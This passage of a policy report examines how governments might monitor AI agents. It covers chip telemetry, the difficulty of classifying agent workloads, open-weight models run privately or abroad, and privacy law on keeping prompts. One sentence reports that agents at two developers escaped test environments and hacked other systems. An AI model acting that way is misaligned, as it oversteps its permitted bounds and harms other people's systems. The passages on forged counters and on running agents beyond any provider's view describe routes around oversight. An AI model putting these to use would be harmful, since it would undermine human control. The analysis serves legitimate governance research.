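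A measurement is of little use if the party being inspected can change it. A cloud company that monitors its customers is fairly well protected against this, because it controls the hardware and the customers control only the software running on it. A company that owns its chips and reports to a government is a harder case, for which Rahman and Tajdari list three protections: a path from the counters that the operator cannot tamper with, a cryptographic signature on the readings, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one.

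Today's chips do not provide these protections. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 has no sealed record of its use, and that whoever controls the computer around it can reset or forge its counters. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode protects data but does not guarantee an accurate record of how the chip was used, and researchers have broken it cheaply.

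Monfared and colleagues therefore looked for signals an inspector could use without trusting either the chip or the computer around it. The inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the correct answer comes late. Some puzzles test how much work the chip can do in parallel, some test how quickly it can do steps that must follow one another, and others test whether data is really in its memory. They also considered three settings in which the inspector can trust some part of the system.

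Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The results are also better evidence that a chip is busy than of what it is doing. One type of puzzle occupies the units that multiply matrices, but matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of a language model's arithmetic in both training and inference. The puzzles also take up time and power that customers would otherwise use.

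| Method | What it can show | What the inspector must be able to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | training or not | the counters, the signed readings and the monitoring program |
| Probe on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | training, inference or non-AI work | the inspector's own probe, with regular access to the site |
| Meter for a data centre (Kimpson and colleagues) | a rhythm like that of training | a sealed meter outside the operator's control |
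| Total energy (Kimpson and colleagues) | a limit on hidden computation | a sealed meter, and confirmation that the declared work ran |
| Check against a declaration (Kimpson) | declared work or not | the inspector's own probe, and witnessed recordings |
| Timed puzzles (Monfared and colleagues) | how busy a chip is | only the inspector's own computer and clock |

A government could install the outside instruments without waiting for a new generation of chips. But Gargiulo and Kulp expect that their probe would need near-continuous supervision on site, which is much more practical for a few large data centres than for every room with a rack of chips.

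### Agents and services are both inference

None of these experiments tested whether a classifier could tell an agent from a service. Rahman and Tajdari used the single label "inference" for runs of language models, image classification, speech recognition and image generation. Even a perfect version of any of these classifiers would therefore label both the shop agent's workload and the translation firm's as "inference".

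Agents might still look different from other inference because they read much more than they write. The difference would show up in arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so memory speed limits workloads below that ratio and arithmetic speed limits those above it. Lau and colleagues calculated that chat peaks at 181 operations per byte on an H100, while agents that operate a desktop reach 886 and coding agents reach 2,409.

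In principle, that difference should affect a chip's power draw, because agents spend a larger share of their computation reading prompts, and reading a prompt draws more power than generating tokens. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the declared work, the monitor flagged every stretch of it, so a current probe can distinguish the two phases of inference.

The trouble is that some services read a lot too. For one square layer of a network, with two-byte numbers, the formula that Lau and colleagues use simplifies to:

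intensity = L ÷ (1 + 2L/d)

where L is the number of tokens the chip processes together and d is the width of the layer. With a width of 4,096, a typical chat prompt of 187 tokens gives about 170 operations per byte, and a coding agent's prompt of about 10,000 tokens gives about 1,700. The translation firm's more elaborate software, which sends the whole contract with every clause, averages 16,950 tokens and comes to about 1,830. By this measure, the translator looks slightly more like an agent than the agent does.

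If the provider reuses its earlier computation, only new tokens would count, perhaps 875 for a coding agent and 100 for the translator. Their intensities would then be about 610 and 95, far enough apart to distinguish them. But servers process many requests together, and 80 such translation requests at once would bring the translator's figure back up to about 1,600. The measurement therefore depends as much on the provider's software as on the customer's work. Chang and colleagues say the observed behaviour of agent workloads in general also depends on the hardware, the serving software and where each component runs.

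Memory use has similar problems. Serving programs usually reserve most of a chip's memory when they start, so the reading may hardly differ between coding agents and chats. A counter that showed how much memory each workload needs would be very informative, because Lau and colleagues estimate that 80 simultaneous coding agents on a small model would need 155 GB, nearly twice what an H100 holds, while 80 chats would need 26 GB.

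Other researchers have measured the energy that agents use, mainly to reduce it. *KAIROS* (2026) divides agent serving into a cycle of reading, generating and waiting for tools, which repeats over many turns while memory use grows unevenly. A power meter might detect this cycle. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) profiles coding agents, mathematical reasoning and continuous serving on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and attributes the differences in energy use to context growth, the amount of output, how requests are grouped and power limits. The provider sets the last two regardless of whether the customer is running an agent.

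Workloads are harder to identify when customers share a chip. The shop agent uses about 2% of the useful capacity of one H100, and while it waits for the bank, the server uses the chip for other customers. The agent's tools may run on a different machine. A probe would record the combined activity of perhaps fifty customers, which would hide one agent's pauses.

Chip measurements would be most likely to reveal the kind of workload in a cluster that runs one kind all day, such as 10,000 copies of the same agent. Finer classification of inference seems possible. Rahman and Tajdari report that a system called WAVE identified inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, but its detailed profiling added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time. A fair test for agents, which does not appear in this research, would run the same model on the same server software, with agents on some chips and long-document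 services on others. It would also match the amounts of text that they read and write. If a classifier could still separate them, it would have found a better signal than prompt length.

A declaration would not solve the problem either, at least in the form that Kimpson tested. If a data centre declared that it only translates contracts, the inspector would record it reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The shop agent does the same things, so each five-second stretch of its work would probably resemble something in the recordings and raise no alarm. A monitor that measured the order and proportion of these phases over several hours might do better, but the proportions would also change whenever the firm received longer contracts.

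### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

The line between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts is inference. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts took 49% of the time in their own training runs, and 58% when the answers were longer. Earlier measurements they cite range from about 70% to over 90%.

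If the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and training on them, a classifier should still detect the training. Suppose each step takes ten minutes and rollouts take 85% of it. Of twenty half-minute readings, 17 would look like inference and three like training. A rule that required most readings to look like training would miss the run, but a rule that checked for regular short bursts of training would detect it.

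Many developers now use separate machines for rollouts, as Cursor did for Composer. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller example from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. A small group of machines trained the model, and a larger group generated rollouts with vLLM, a program that companies also use to serve customers. The rollout machines never update the weights, so they lack the sign of training that Gargiulo and Kulp found clearest.

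A classifier could still find the machines that do the updates. But if 200 chips train the model and 800 generate rollouts, even a perfect classifier would label the 800 as inference. An authority that calculated total training compute from those labels would leave out most of the chips involved.

Rollouts do differ from the ordinary serving of customers, and Gholipour and colleagues list five differences. The trainer has a whole batch of tasks at the start instead of waiting for customers to send them. The time when the batch finishes matters, not how quickly each answer arrives. The same tasks often recur. The model changes between batches, so saved computation goes out of date. Finally, the outputs must include exact token probabilities that agree with the training software's own calculations.

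Some of these differences could leave physical traces. When a batch starts, all the chips become busy together, then some sit idle after the shorter rollouts finish until the longest ones are done. The load on a service with human customers would instead follow the working day. The clearest trace may be the arrival of new weights, since a normal service rarely replaces its model. Mellum 2 has about 12 billion weights, so a full copy at two bytes each is about 24 GB, and every rollout machine needs the new version after each update. An inspector who measured the traffic between machines might well notice these transfers.

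Developers are making these traces fainter to save money. The JetBrains system let rollouts continue during training, so the chips did not have to start and stop together. Gholipour and colleagues describe another system that speeds up the transfer of weights about sevenfold by exploiting the fact that fewer than 2% of them change in a step. A third, called ROSE, generates rollouts on idle chips that serve customers, so the same chip may answer a customer one minute and help train a model the next.

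Even if chip measurements could reliably identify rollouts, they would not show whether the model was learning to work as an agent. Agent rollouts involve more repeated reading and more waiting for tools than single-answer rollouts, which might distinguish the two when a run contains only one type. The Mellum 2 runs contained both. Of the 260,500 training tasks for the version that answers directly, 14% were for using tools as an agent, and the rest covered mathematics, programming, reasoning, general knowledge and following instructions. The same chips trained the model on all of these tasks in a single run.

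## Agents that run outside any provider's view

Customer checks, usage reports and most chip measurements work only if someone other than the agent's operator can see the inference. If the shop's owner buys sixteen chips and runs a downloaded model on them, nobody else sees the inference. An authority has the same problem if the owner rents from a cloud company in a country without reporting rules, or if the shop belongs to the company that developed the model.

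### The best models anyone can download

Three large open-weight models came out between late October and early December 2026. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and Amazon released Ergo.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. It scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and reports a score of 41% on the same benchmark, but it compares Large 4 with K3, not K3.1 Pro.

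Amazon (2026) compared all three with closed models on public tests and on tasks from its own businesses, whose data it keeps out of training. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are current closed models, and GPT-5.5 is from the previous generation.

| Test (scores out of 100) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
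| AutomationBench-AA, public | 70.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 47.3 |
| DeepSWE, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| AI SWE, held out | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, held out | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

The best open models match the closed ones on these two public tests. They fall behind on Amazon's own held-out tasks, and furthest behind on the very long ones, which are probably the closest to running a shop all month. The held-out results seem the better guide, since developers may have tuned their models for the public tests. Ergo's held-out scores are somewhat suspect because its maker chose the tasks, but that doesn't explain the gap between K3.1 Pro, at 13.1, and Fable, at 72.6.

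Ergo and K3.1 Pro still beat GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks, so the gap may be mostly a time lag. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January. For cyber abilities, the October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months. At that pace, an open model as good as Fable 5.2 would appear in the first half of 2027, though a gap of more than 50 points on long tasks could take longer to close. Goemans and colleagues point out that someone who can use an open-weight model doesn't need to trick a closed one into misbehaving.

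A developer's last chance to control an open-weight model is before release. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities, and reports that the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. Users can remove refusals more easily than they can add knowledge the model never acquired. But it is hard to see what data a developer could leave out to prevent people from building general agents. In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo sorts a weekend's customer-support email from a single prompt. That ability is useful in a bounded service, and it is also much of the shop agent's job.

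### The hardware a private agent needs

K3.1 Pro should need about the same hardware as K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights that take up 1.56 terabytes. On Moonshot AI's page for K3, a user reports running it on 16 H200 chips in two machines, generating 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and about 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. Google Cloud publishes a guide for running K3 on 16 newer chips. According to the hosting company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficiency.

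Sixteen chips are more than enough to run an agent for one shop. If the agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, about 4 million of its 100 million tokens a month are output. The machine could generate those in about 64 hours, plus the time it takes to process the input.

Sixteen chips are also very poor value for one shop. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, they cost about $17,000 to $35,000 a month. Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the agent would cost about $230 a month there. Price alone will keep most small firms with a provider. The exceptions are firms that run many agents and people who will pay a lot to avoid notice.

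The machine had room for about 309,000 tokens of history. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues studied had a median of 119,000 tokens per call, so only two would fit at once. But 16 H200s match the computing speed of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

Somewhat older or smaller models need far less hardware. Alpha Insights, a personal blog, reports that Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, ran on two Mac Studio desktop computers at 24 tokens per second in January 2026. Mistral Large 4 is about the same size but uses 49 billion weights per token, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), while K2.5 uses 32 billion. A compressed copy of Large 4 might therefore run at about 16 tokens per second on the same desktops. Google's much smaller Gemma 4 26B fits on a single 16-gigabyte graphics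 card, according to the cloud company GMI Cloud.

### Clouds in countries that do not take part

An owner who doesn't want to buy chips can rent them abroad. Distance hardly matters when an agent waits several seconds between calls. The owner can also buy K3.1 Pro by the token from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Moonshot would see as much of the shop agent as an American provider would, but the owner's government would have no claim on Moonshot's records.

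The new US rule on remote access would not help, because it covers large-scale supply to Chinese companies, not small purchases from them.

No good figure exists for the size of this gap, partly because nobody knows which countries would refuse to take part. The closest is Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Other countries might also refuse, and some Chinese-owned chips may be in countries that agree to take part.

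A gap of even 5% of the world's AI compute could be enough to run millions of agents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading American developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips in December 2025. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, so the total would be above 12 million, and 5% of it above 600,000. If 760 chips can run 10,000 shop agents, as the November export rule's threshold suggested, 600,000 could run about eight million.

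### Agents inside the companies that build models

A company that develops models also runs agents for its own work, and a rule about checking customers doesn't cover those agents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, but the cloud companies' records would not show which chips were running agents.

These agents could use a very large amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it divided its compute that year about evenly between serving users and its own research and training. If a tenth of the research half ran agents, that would be about 87,000 chips, enough for more than a million copies of the shop agent. OpenAI doesn't publish the real proportion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, the same number that 600,000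 shop agents would use, although some of those tokens may have come from other companies' models.

Reuters, citing a Bloomberg story, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The incidents involved no customer whose identity anyone could have checked.

It is unclear whether European law covers this kind of work. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo which concludes that the Act does apply to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has properly worked out what this means for inference.

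This gap should be the easiest to close, at least technically. Only a few companies train the leading models, and they can keep complete logs of their own agents. An inspector with a legal right to read those logs would know more about these companies than any model provider knows about the shop.

### How much inference a few companies handle

Google has said that it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second. The research group Exponential View estimates the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens every three months, or about 5 billion per second, so Google would account for roughly a quarter.

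Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If inference is distributed in proportion to chip ownership, about 70% of it runs on hardware owned by these five American companies.

That figure is uncertain. Companies split their chips between training and inference in different proportions, the token counts don't distinguish search summaries from agent steps, and private machines are easy to miss. The true share could plausibly be 55% or 85%. The evidence that inference is concentrated is much stronger than the evidence for how concentrated it is, and neither shows what share of *agents* the five companies host.

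These companies would mostly be hosts, which don't see prompts. The leading model providers see prompts, but probably for a smaller share of the total, because other companies use most of the world's AI compute and the leading providers spend much of their own on research.

### Partial coverage and falling costs

Supporters of inference controls could accept all these gaps and still argue that the most dangerous agents will be very capable and very numerous, and so will need more chips than anyone can easily hide. A million shop agents would need about 76,000 chips. The best agents for long tasks also run on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a provider.

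Economies of scale strengthen this reply. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, or about 5,600 per chip. The user with 16 H200s got about nine per chip from K3. The comparison is unfair to the smaller machine, which had older chips, ran a model almost three times as large and handled only 54 requests at a time. Its output was also still rising when the test ended. But a big operator can serve hundreds of requests with each pass through the weights, which a person running one agent can't do, so anyone who wants to run millions of agents has a strong reason to use a large data centre.

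How much this helps depends on the danger. An agent that gathers money and influence by running thousands of copies of itself needs a data centre, but one that breaks into a single rival's customer database may need sixteen chips or fewer. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

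The reply also weakens as inference gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If the number of chips needed falls as fast as the cost, the 10,000 shop agents that need 760 chips today would need about 84 in a year and nine in two years at the slowest rate. At the fastest rate, they would need a single chip within a year.

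Agents may not follow that curve, because long histories are expensive to serve. Epoch AI estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second in reply to 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million in reply to 128,000-token prompts. Demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. That would keep the strongest agents in large data centres but move ordinary agents to models that fit on private hardware.

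Agents with any given level of ability will probably be able to run outside any provider's view within a few years, and perhaps much sooner. But the best closed models keep improving, so an authority with partial coverage could still see each new level of ability some months before it spreads. The estimated lead is four to seven months for open-weight models, and up to a year for models that run on consumer graphics cards. Defenders could use that time to find and fix the flaws that the next open-weight agent would exploit. To get the full benefit, the authority would also have to see developers' internal agents, because a developer's staff can use a new model before customers do.

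## What monitoring costs in privacy and confidentiality

To use that lead, an authority has to examine records of other people's work or have a provider examine them. Most of those people run coding assistants, small shops and translation services, and have given nobody a reason to investigate them. What they lose depends on which records the authority asks for.

### From power readings to prompts

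Five kinds of data could tell an authority something about the shop agent. The table lists them from the least intrusive to the most.

| Data | What it shows about the agent | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip readings | that a chip shared by perhaps fifty customers is doing inference | almost nothing about any one customer |
| Billing totals | 100 million tokens a month | who the owner is, and how fast the business is growing |
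| Request timing | calls at all hours, in long chains | working hours, holidays, busy seasons |
| Tool-call records | refunds, orders, emails sent | names of suppliers and customers, and what each one paid |
| Full content | the instruction to run and grow the business, and every step since | complaints, the highest price the owner would pay a supplier, anything people mention in an email |

Usefulness for recognising an agent rises in almost the same order, and only the full content includes the goal.

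To confirm that the translation firm only translates, a reviewer would have to read some of its clients' contracts. Much of the information in the shop's records also belongs to people who never chose the model provider. The customer with the broken lamp, for example, wrote to a shop and may have mentioned that the lamp was a present for someone in hospital. Ansari, citing Bernabei and colleagues, notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

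As a compromise, a program could read only the standing instructions and the list of tools, not the emails. That would be enough to tell the two firms apart. Instructions can contain business secrets, such as how large a refund to offer before arguing, but they seldom concern private individuals. An owner can still hide the goal from the provider, so this check works mainly on owners who don't try to hide it.

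The ranking is only approximate, because data that looks harmless can reveal content. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, which used the size and timing of encrypted packets to guess whether someone was asking a chatbot about money laundering. It worked well against many of the models they tested, without breaking the encryption.

### What providers keep now

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its developer interface for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts and responses. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep this content after processing a request. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had that option, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

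Zero data retention is easier for a bounded service than for an agent, because an agent needs a memory. OpenAI offers it for single calls to a model, but not for its hosted agents, whose stored state remains until the customer deletes it. The customer can avoid this by running the agent's loop on a private server and sending the history with each call. The outside tools an agent uses have their own retention policies, so a bank or a search company may keep data that the model provider has deleted.

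Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini interface for 55 days to detect misuse, but paying customers can request zero retention for a particular project. Google's business platform also has a stricter tier, with mandatory retention, for models it designates "Advanced AI", according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

In June 2026, Anthropic made data retention a condition of using its best models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 or their successors. Older models are unaffected. AWS offers the covered models on its Bedrock service only to customers who have agreed to share data with Anthropic, and Google has a similar condition.

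Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, or spread an espionage campaign over weeks. This applies more to agents than to services, since a long-running agent makes a series of small requests. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of reviewers can open some of them, for instance after an automated system flags one, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

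Many customers in regulated industries found it hard to accept the rule against using the most capable models without retention. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for patterns and sends any warning to the customer, with no review by Anthropic's staff. The system entered public beta in November, and its warnings contain no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Until the system is ready for everyone, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention as an exception, but Anthropic may withdraw that permission (Anthropic, *Covered Models*).

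OpenAI took the opposite public position in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep the option and previewed Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across requests. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but not the content. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, when a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule picks one, the system writes an encrypted copy to the customer's own storage, where it must stay for 30 days. Under "zero retention", the customer therefore keeps this data for OpenAI's software to use.

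OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers after written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read content flagged by its classifiers. Even for customers who keep zero retention, OpenAI retains images that may show child sexual abuse, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

Customers have mostly had to trust these promises. In November, the hosting company Vercel introduced a label for providers that have had an outside security firm check their zero-retention claims by examining their code and testing live traffic. *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* (Lagonsin, 2026) names three companies that have begun audits.

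The two companies' designs send warnings to different places. A warning to the owner helps if a thief steals the shop's login or the agent starts attacking other systems against the owner's wishes. But if the owner has told the agent to flood a rival with false reviews, Anthropic's new system would warn the person responsible, whereas OpenAI would at least learn the category of the problem. Under either design, a government learns nothing unless the provider or the customer tells it.

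### The ChatGPT preservation order

Records that a company keeps for one purpose can be used for another. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their articles. They feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

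The order included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to developers without zero retention, but not to the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. When a user complained that the order amounted to mass surveillance, Wang answered that a private company was holding private data for a lawsuit, and that the court was not a law-enforcement agency.

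OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The publishers also wanted to read users' conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed that order in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it came from OpenAI's ordinary records, not from the chats that the first order had stopped OpenAI from deleting.

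The court limited how the publishers' lawyers could use the chats, but the conversations of millions of people who had asked a chatbot for help still became a source of evidence in a dispute about newspaper articles. Agent logs would be harder to make anonymous, because records of payments and messages consist largely of names and amounts. A law requiring providers to keep such logs for safety inspectors would also make them available to divorce lawyers, tax authorities and competitors with a plausible lawsuit. Legislators could restrict later uses, but the customers unaffected by the 2025 order were mostly those whose data OpenAI did not have.

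### European limits on general retention

The Court of Justice of the European Union has spent more than a decade on a similar question about telephone and internet records. A 2006 EU directive made communications companies keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said, for six months to two years. The Court struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It found that the data could support very precise conclusions about people's private lives, and that the directive covered practically everyone, without requiring any link to crime, and set too few limits on who could see the records.

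*Tele2 Sverige* (2016) extended this to national laws. A member state could not require "general and indiscriminate" retention of such data, even to fight serious crime. It could require targeted retention, such as for a group of people or an area with some connection to serious crime. A court or independent body normally had to approve access to the data in advance.

Later rulings added exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. It also allowed general retention of customers' civil identities and, to fight serious crime, of the internet addresses that connections come from. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that imposed a general retention duty, even though it required providers to keep location data for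 only four weeks and most other data for only ten.

A law requiring every model provider to keep every prompt for 30 days would closely resemble the rules the Court rejected, and would be worse in one respect because prompts are content. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court said that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. A requirement to keep know-your-customer files is more likely to be upheld, because those files resemble the identity data that the Court lets states retain.

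These cases do not settle the matter for AI, because most of them rest on a directive about electronic communications services, and it is unclear whether a company that runs a model for its customers provides such a service. A request from the shop agent to its model may not be a "communication" between people. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply to an EU law on AI logs, so the Court could reach a similar result on that basis. The AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

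The rulings limit what governments can demand, but Anthropic's 30-day and Google's 55-day retention periods are the companies' own policies. Those policies fall under the EU's general data-protection law, which requires a company to have a definite purpose for personal data and to keep it no longer than necessary for that purpose.

To keep logs only for general agents with access to money, a provider must first know which customers run general agents, and it needs the logs to find out. Owners could declare their agents, and the law could require providers to keep logs for declared agents, but this again depends on honesty. A rule based on something the provider can see without reading much, such as a connected payment tool, would be easier to defend.

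### American law on records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, that protection generally does not cover information a person has voluntarily given to a company. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). On a simple reading of the doctrine, the government could obtain the shop owner's prompts without a warrant because the owner gave them to the model provider.

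*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) makes that reading doubtful. Police had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's mobile-phone companies without a warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining even seven days of these records was a search. It stressed that the records reveal a great deal and that a phone creates them automatically, without any real choice by its owner. The majority called the decision narrow and left the older cases in place.

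How this applies to inference is unsettled. Typed prompts are more voluntary than location signals, but they are also closer to letters and emails, and a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant for the content of emails. The case for protection under *Carpenter* may be stronger for agent logs than for typed prompts, because the owner types one instruction and the software then produces thousands of records a month without the owner doing anything more.

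The provider has rights of its own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral party review the demand first. However, the Court had upheld the main record-keeping and reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974. Duties to keep customer files and report defined events therefore look more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to open logs whenever an inspector asks.

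Congress added protection in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The government can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena, but needs a court order for more detailed records and, in practice, a warrant for content. The Act also bars covered companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, except with consent or in emergencies. A monthly usage report about a named customer would therefore probably need a new law, while totals across all customers would not.

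The Act covers companies that offer the public either communication services or computer storage and processing. A model provider seems to fall in the second group. But the Act protects content held by companies in that group only if they may not access it for purposes other than storage and processing. A court might decide that scanning prompts for misuse goes beyond those purposes, in which case safety monitoring would weaken customers' legal protection.

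Foreign customers also worry about the American government seeing their data. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, describe the French backlash against the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American courts reach data on servers abroad. They also report that French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plan for cloud identity checks threatened privacy and trade secrets. That plan covered names, payment details and facts about training runs, which is far less information than an agent's full log contains. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information. This would help a French firm that distrusts the American government, unless it also distrusts its own.

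### Trade secrets, privilege and health records

Some information loses its value or legal protection when the wrong person sees it. In the United States, a company can claim a trade secret only if it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It can meet that requirement and still share the information with a model provider under a confidentiality agreement. A government archive of agent logs from thousands of companies would be a much greater risk, if only because it would attract thieves. A thief who read the shop agent's log before its yearly negotiation would know the worst terms the owner would accept.

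Legal privilege lets clients keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court, and disclosure to outsiders can destroy it. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that documents a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect his inputs and disclose them to others. A law firm that uses AI under a strict contract is in a better position, but the ruling suggests that what a provider may keep and disclose can affect whether the law treats material as confidential. This is a serious concern for a firm that translates contracts for lawyers.

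HIPAA, the main American law on health records, requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles patient data for it. The law doesn't automatically forbid the company from retaining that data. OpenAI, for example, lets customers with such a contract process health data through some of its services even when it retains the data, though not through live web search. HIPAA also allows disclosures that another law requires, so a reporting duty for agents could override its protections. Patients would then lose some privacy even though the hospital was acting lawfully.

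People also tell chatbots things that no profession's rules cover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared such conversations to those with a doctor or a lawyer in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) and wanted similar protection for them. OpenAI would benefit from that protection, since it would make lawsuits like the publishers' harder to pursue. The comparison still seems fair for someone describing symptoms. It is weaker for an agent that spends money and writes to strangers, because the people affected have their own claim to know what happened.

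### Learning less from the same records

Engineers have three replies to all this: publish only aggregates, open logs only after an alarm, or let a sealed program do the reading.

Anthropic described a system of the first kind, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. A model then names and describes each cluster, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person. Staff see categories such as "web and mobile app development", the largest in a study of a million conversations, but do not see which user made which request.

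A government could use a system like Clio to learn what share of inference goes to agents with open-ended goals, and whether more of them handle money than last year. That would be very useful for deciding whether to regulate, with little loss of privacy. But Clio protects privacy by hiding individuals, so it would also hide a single dangerous agent, whose cluster would be too small to appear. Finding a particular agent means giving up that anonymity. When Anthropic used Clio to find a network of spam accounts whose conversations each looked innocent, authorised staff had to trace the cluster back to the accounts, under stricter access rules, before the company could act.

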